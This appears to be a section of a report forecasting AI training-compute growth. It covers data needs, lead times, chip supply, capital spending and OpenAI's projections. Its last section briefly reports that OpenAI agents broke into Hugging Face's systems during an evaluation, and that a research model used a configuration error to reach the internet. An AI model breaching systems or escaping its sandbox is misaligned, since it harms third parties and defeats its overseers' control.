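The outlook for data has worsened because mixture-of-experts models need more of it, as Vladimir Nesov points out in his forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). A model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that uses a thirty-second needs about six times as many. Meta had measured an optimum of 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3, so Nesov considered 240 tokens per active parameter plausible for the sparser design. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 2.8 quadrillion tokens, compared with about 820 trillion under the Chinchilla rule.

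Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss, according to research that Nesov cites, but they also discard most web text because its quality is too low. Nesov's calculation is about pre-training, and a developer short of text could still use more compute for reinforcement learning, provided that more of it keeps improving the model. Nesov doubted in 2025 that anyone had shown that it does.

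### Longer lead times

Even if enough chips and power can be supplied by 2030, they have to be ordered years ahead. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Edelman and Ho argue that these lead times will slow growth well before any physical limit does.

The argument starts from uncertainty about returns. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next one. How soon they can decide depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the model. Lead times get longer as projects get bigger:

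| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

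Edelman and Ho suggest that every tenfold increase in compute adds a year to lead times. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that the total was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 factors of ten, so adding one year for each would move the date only to 2032. The delays have to accumulate to reach 2035. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase takes a year, plus however much lead times have lengthened since 2025. The increases then take 5.3 years and the longer lead times add 4.9, which gives late 2035. The result is sensitive to the assumed increase in lead time. Near the end of the article, Edelman and Ho give it as eight months per tenfold step, and say that four months is plausible. The same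 calculation gives early 2034 with eight months and the middle of 2032 with four.

The 2.2x figure measures growth in OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The company's computing capacity grew about 4x a year over a similar period, because a dollar bought more computing power each year. Spending is the right measure for estimating when a trillion-dollar cluster will be built, but 2.2x is not comparable with the 4x to 5x growth in training compute. The figure is also out of date, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

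Edelman and Ho discuss several objections to their own argument. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Better benchmarks might let investors estimate a model's likely returns before it is on sale. Developers can also put a larger share of their existing compute into training, which Edelman and Ho thought would let training runs keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years.

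OpenAI has not yet used that last option, as the share it gives to one run seems to have fallen. But raising the share from Astra's 15 percent to 50 percent would allow a run only 3.3 times as large, less than ten months of growth at 4.5x a year.

Construction since 2025 supports the lead times in the table better than it supports the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI now says companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, near the low end of the estimate for very large sites. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, whereas the dashboard shows it reaching 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. More importantly, companies haven't waited for one generation of data centres to pay off before ordering the next. If they start projects in parallel, a longer lead time delays each project without slowing the rate at which new ones finish. The predicted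 slowdown would become more plausible if investors became more cautious.

### The developers' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small part of its output. At the end of 2025, they probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation, and the five largest developers together used less than half. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You worked out how long this room for growth might last. Suppose the two companies have a 20 percent share and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is

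20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent in about five.

Using the October figure shortens that considerably. If the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, the total in operation will eventually grow at about the same rate. The share would then double every year and a half and reach 100 percent in the middle of 2029, though other buyers would compete for the chips long before that.

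The 2.5x figure may be a little pessimistic. Growth looks slow partly because it is being compared with 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 came to market. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI.

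Once the leading developers hold most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. You calculates that if performance per dollar improves 1.3x to 1.49x a year, capital spending would then have to grow 2.7x to 3.1x a year to keep compute growing 4x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which is already almost 1 percent of gross world product, spending would reach $7 trillion to $9.5 trillion in 2029. You considers this possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

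### Capital spending

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to almost double in 2026 and then level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The table gives a rough estimate of the resulting chip supply, assuming that chip sales stay in proportion to this spending and that performance per dollar improves 1.4x a year.

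| Year | Capital spending | Chips sold to date (H100e) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 million | 3x |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 55 million | 2.7x |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 124 million | 2.3x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 229 million | 1.9x |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 364 million | 1.6x |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 571 million | 1.6x |

If spending stayed flat, there would still be enough chips for the run that Epoch judged feasible. The 20 million H100e needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 3.5 percent of all the chips sold by the end of 2030, while Astra's cluster was roughly 1 percent of the chips sold by the time OpenAI trained Astra. Growth of 4.5x a year from Grok 4 would lead to a run of 9.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2030, which would need about 92 million H100e, a fifth of the world's total. That is as large a share as OpenAI and Anthropic together had for all their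 work at the end of 2025.

Analysts' consensus forecasts of capital spending in later years deserve little trust, since their forecasts have been far too low even for the current year. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Forecasts for three or four years ahead may look flat simply because few analysts want to commit to higher figures.

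Growth may slow for financial reasons, however. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes an Epoch AI analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies as a group would then have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at that pace. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity. If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, new computing capacity would grow about 1.7x a year.

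Outside investors may well pay for several more years of expansion. S&P Global (2026) argues that investment cycles turn when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. It reports a consensus that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will account for 52 percent of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 30 percent in 2025. As that share grows, there is less room to raise it further.

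### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from the cost of a single training system. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a cluster with a peak of about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nesov expected the company's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a peak of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Peak performance would then have risen about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year.

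The leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov put the 2026 Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion, so costs were growing about 2.35x a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably impossible without a transformative commercial success. His projected 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as performance per dollar improves, by 1.4x a year. It would take another 22 years at that rate to repeat the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028.

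The 3.55x figure measures the computing power of a whole site, and a developer need not use all of it for one model. OpenAI trained Astra on just over 100,000 chips, about a quarter of what Nesov expected at Abilene. Peak speed grew only about 2.4x a year from GPT-4's cluster to Astra's, over the same four years. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor, which suggests that Nesov's 2026 system will still arrive, but later than he expected.

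The slowdown might also be milder than Nesov predicted. One commenter on his essay multiplied growth in chip production by improvement in the chips, and expected growth of 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56x a year after the slowdown. Another thought that most of Nvidia's profit margin might disappear by 2030, which would make data centres with its chips 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent saving happens only once and is worth less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year.

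Revenue growth is the best argument against Nesov's date. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI, which calls that pace almost certainly unsustainable. A $770 billion system would cost about $150 billion a year over five years, a little over three times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. A company of that size would have other expenses, but it could also use the same chips to serve customers. Nesov made his forecast conditional on AI not succeeding commercially on a very large scale, and that condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

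Construction plans give less reason than revenue to expect rapid growth to continue. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million H100e. If Hyperion takes the record with 3.7 million in January 2028, single-site capacity will have grown about 2.2x a year from November 2026, compared with about 3.3x a year since 2024 (a doubling every seven months). Another site could still overtake Hyperion, since a company that starts soon could finish a gigawatt-scale data centre by the end of 2028.

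These sites could sustain the trend in training compute a while longer if their owners devoted each whole site to a single training run. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 would provide 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the level implied for November 2026 by growth of 4.5x a year from Grok 4. The same run on Hyperion would provide 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about half the level implied for January 2028. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic would close that gap. Beyond 2028, continuing the trend would require sites larger than Hyperion or training across several sites.

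### OpenAI's forecast and its modelled effect

OpenAI's spending forecasts, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, also point to slower growth from about 2028. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker convert these forecasts into estimates of research compute, which covers experiments as well as training.

The paper then estimates what the slowdown would do to AI capabilities. It measures them by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a human would need, that it completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Since both compute and time horizons had grown exponentially at steady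 rates, they derive

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in time horizon.

With OpenAI's projected compute, a model reaches a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is 7 years. It is longer because more of the progress towards that milestone has to happen after the slowdown begins.

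The assumption about algorithms matters most. In the model, AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute, which rules out rapid improvement driven by software alone. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. In a small supporting experiment, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found a nearly linear relationship between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with some sign of flattening at the top. Allowing for this flattening lengthens the projected delays, from 2 years to 7 for a one-week horizon.

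The baseline is METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. Faster progress since then would bring both sets of dates forward. The compute forecast is also a year old, and companies often revise such forecasts.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also slowed training for reasons other than cost or supply. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release and says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

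A second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

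Interruptions this short hardly affect the growth rate. If the two pauses together delayed the next record run by 25 days, the largest run on any given date would be about 10 percent smaller than with uninterrupted growth of 4.5x a year. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so the first run afterwards can be larger and make up some of the loss.

New safeguards have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, and reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference. If all of a run's compute carried that overhead, the result would be a one-time loss of about six weeks of growth at 4.5x a year. Withholding a finished model could distort the series more, because the record dates models by their release and a model that is never released may not appear in it.
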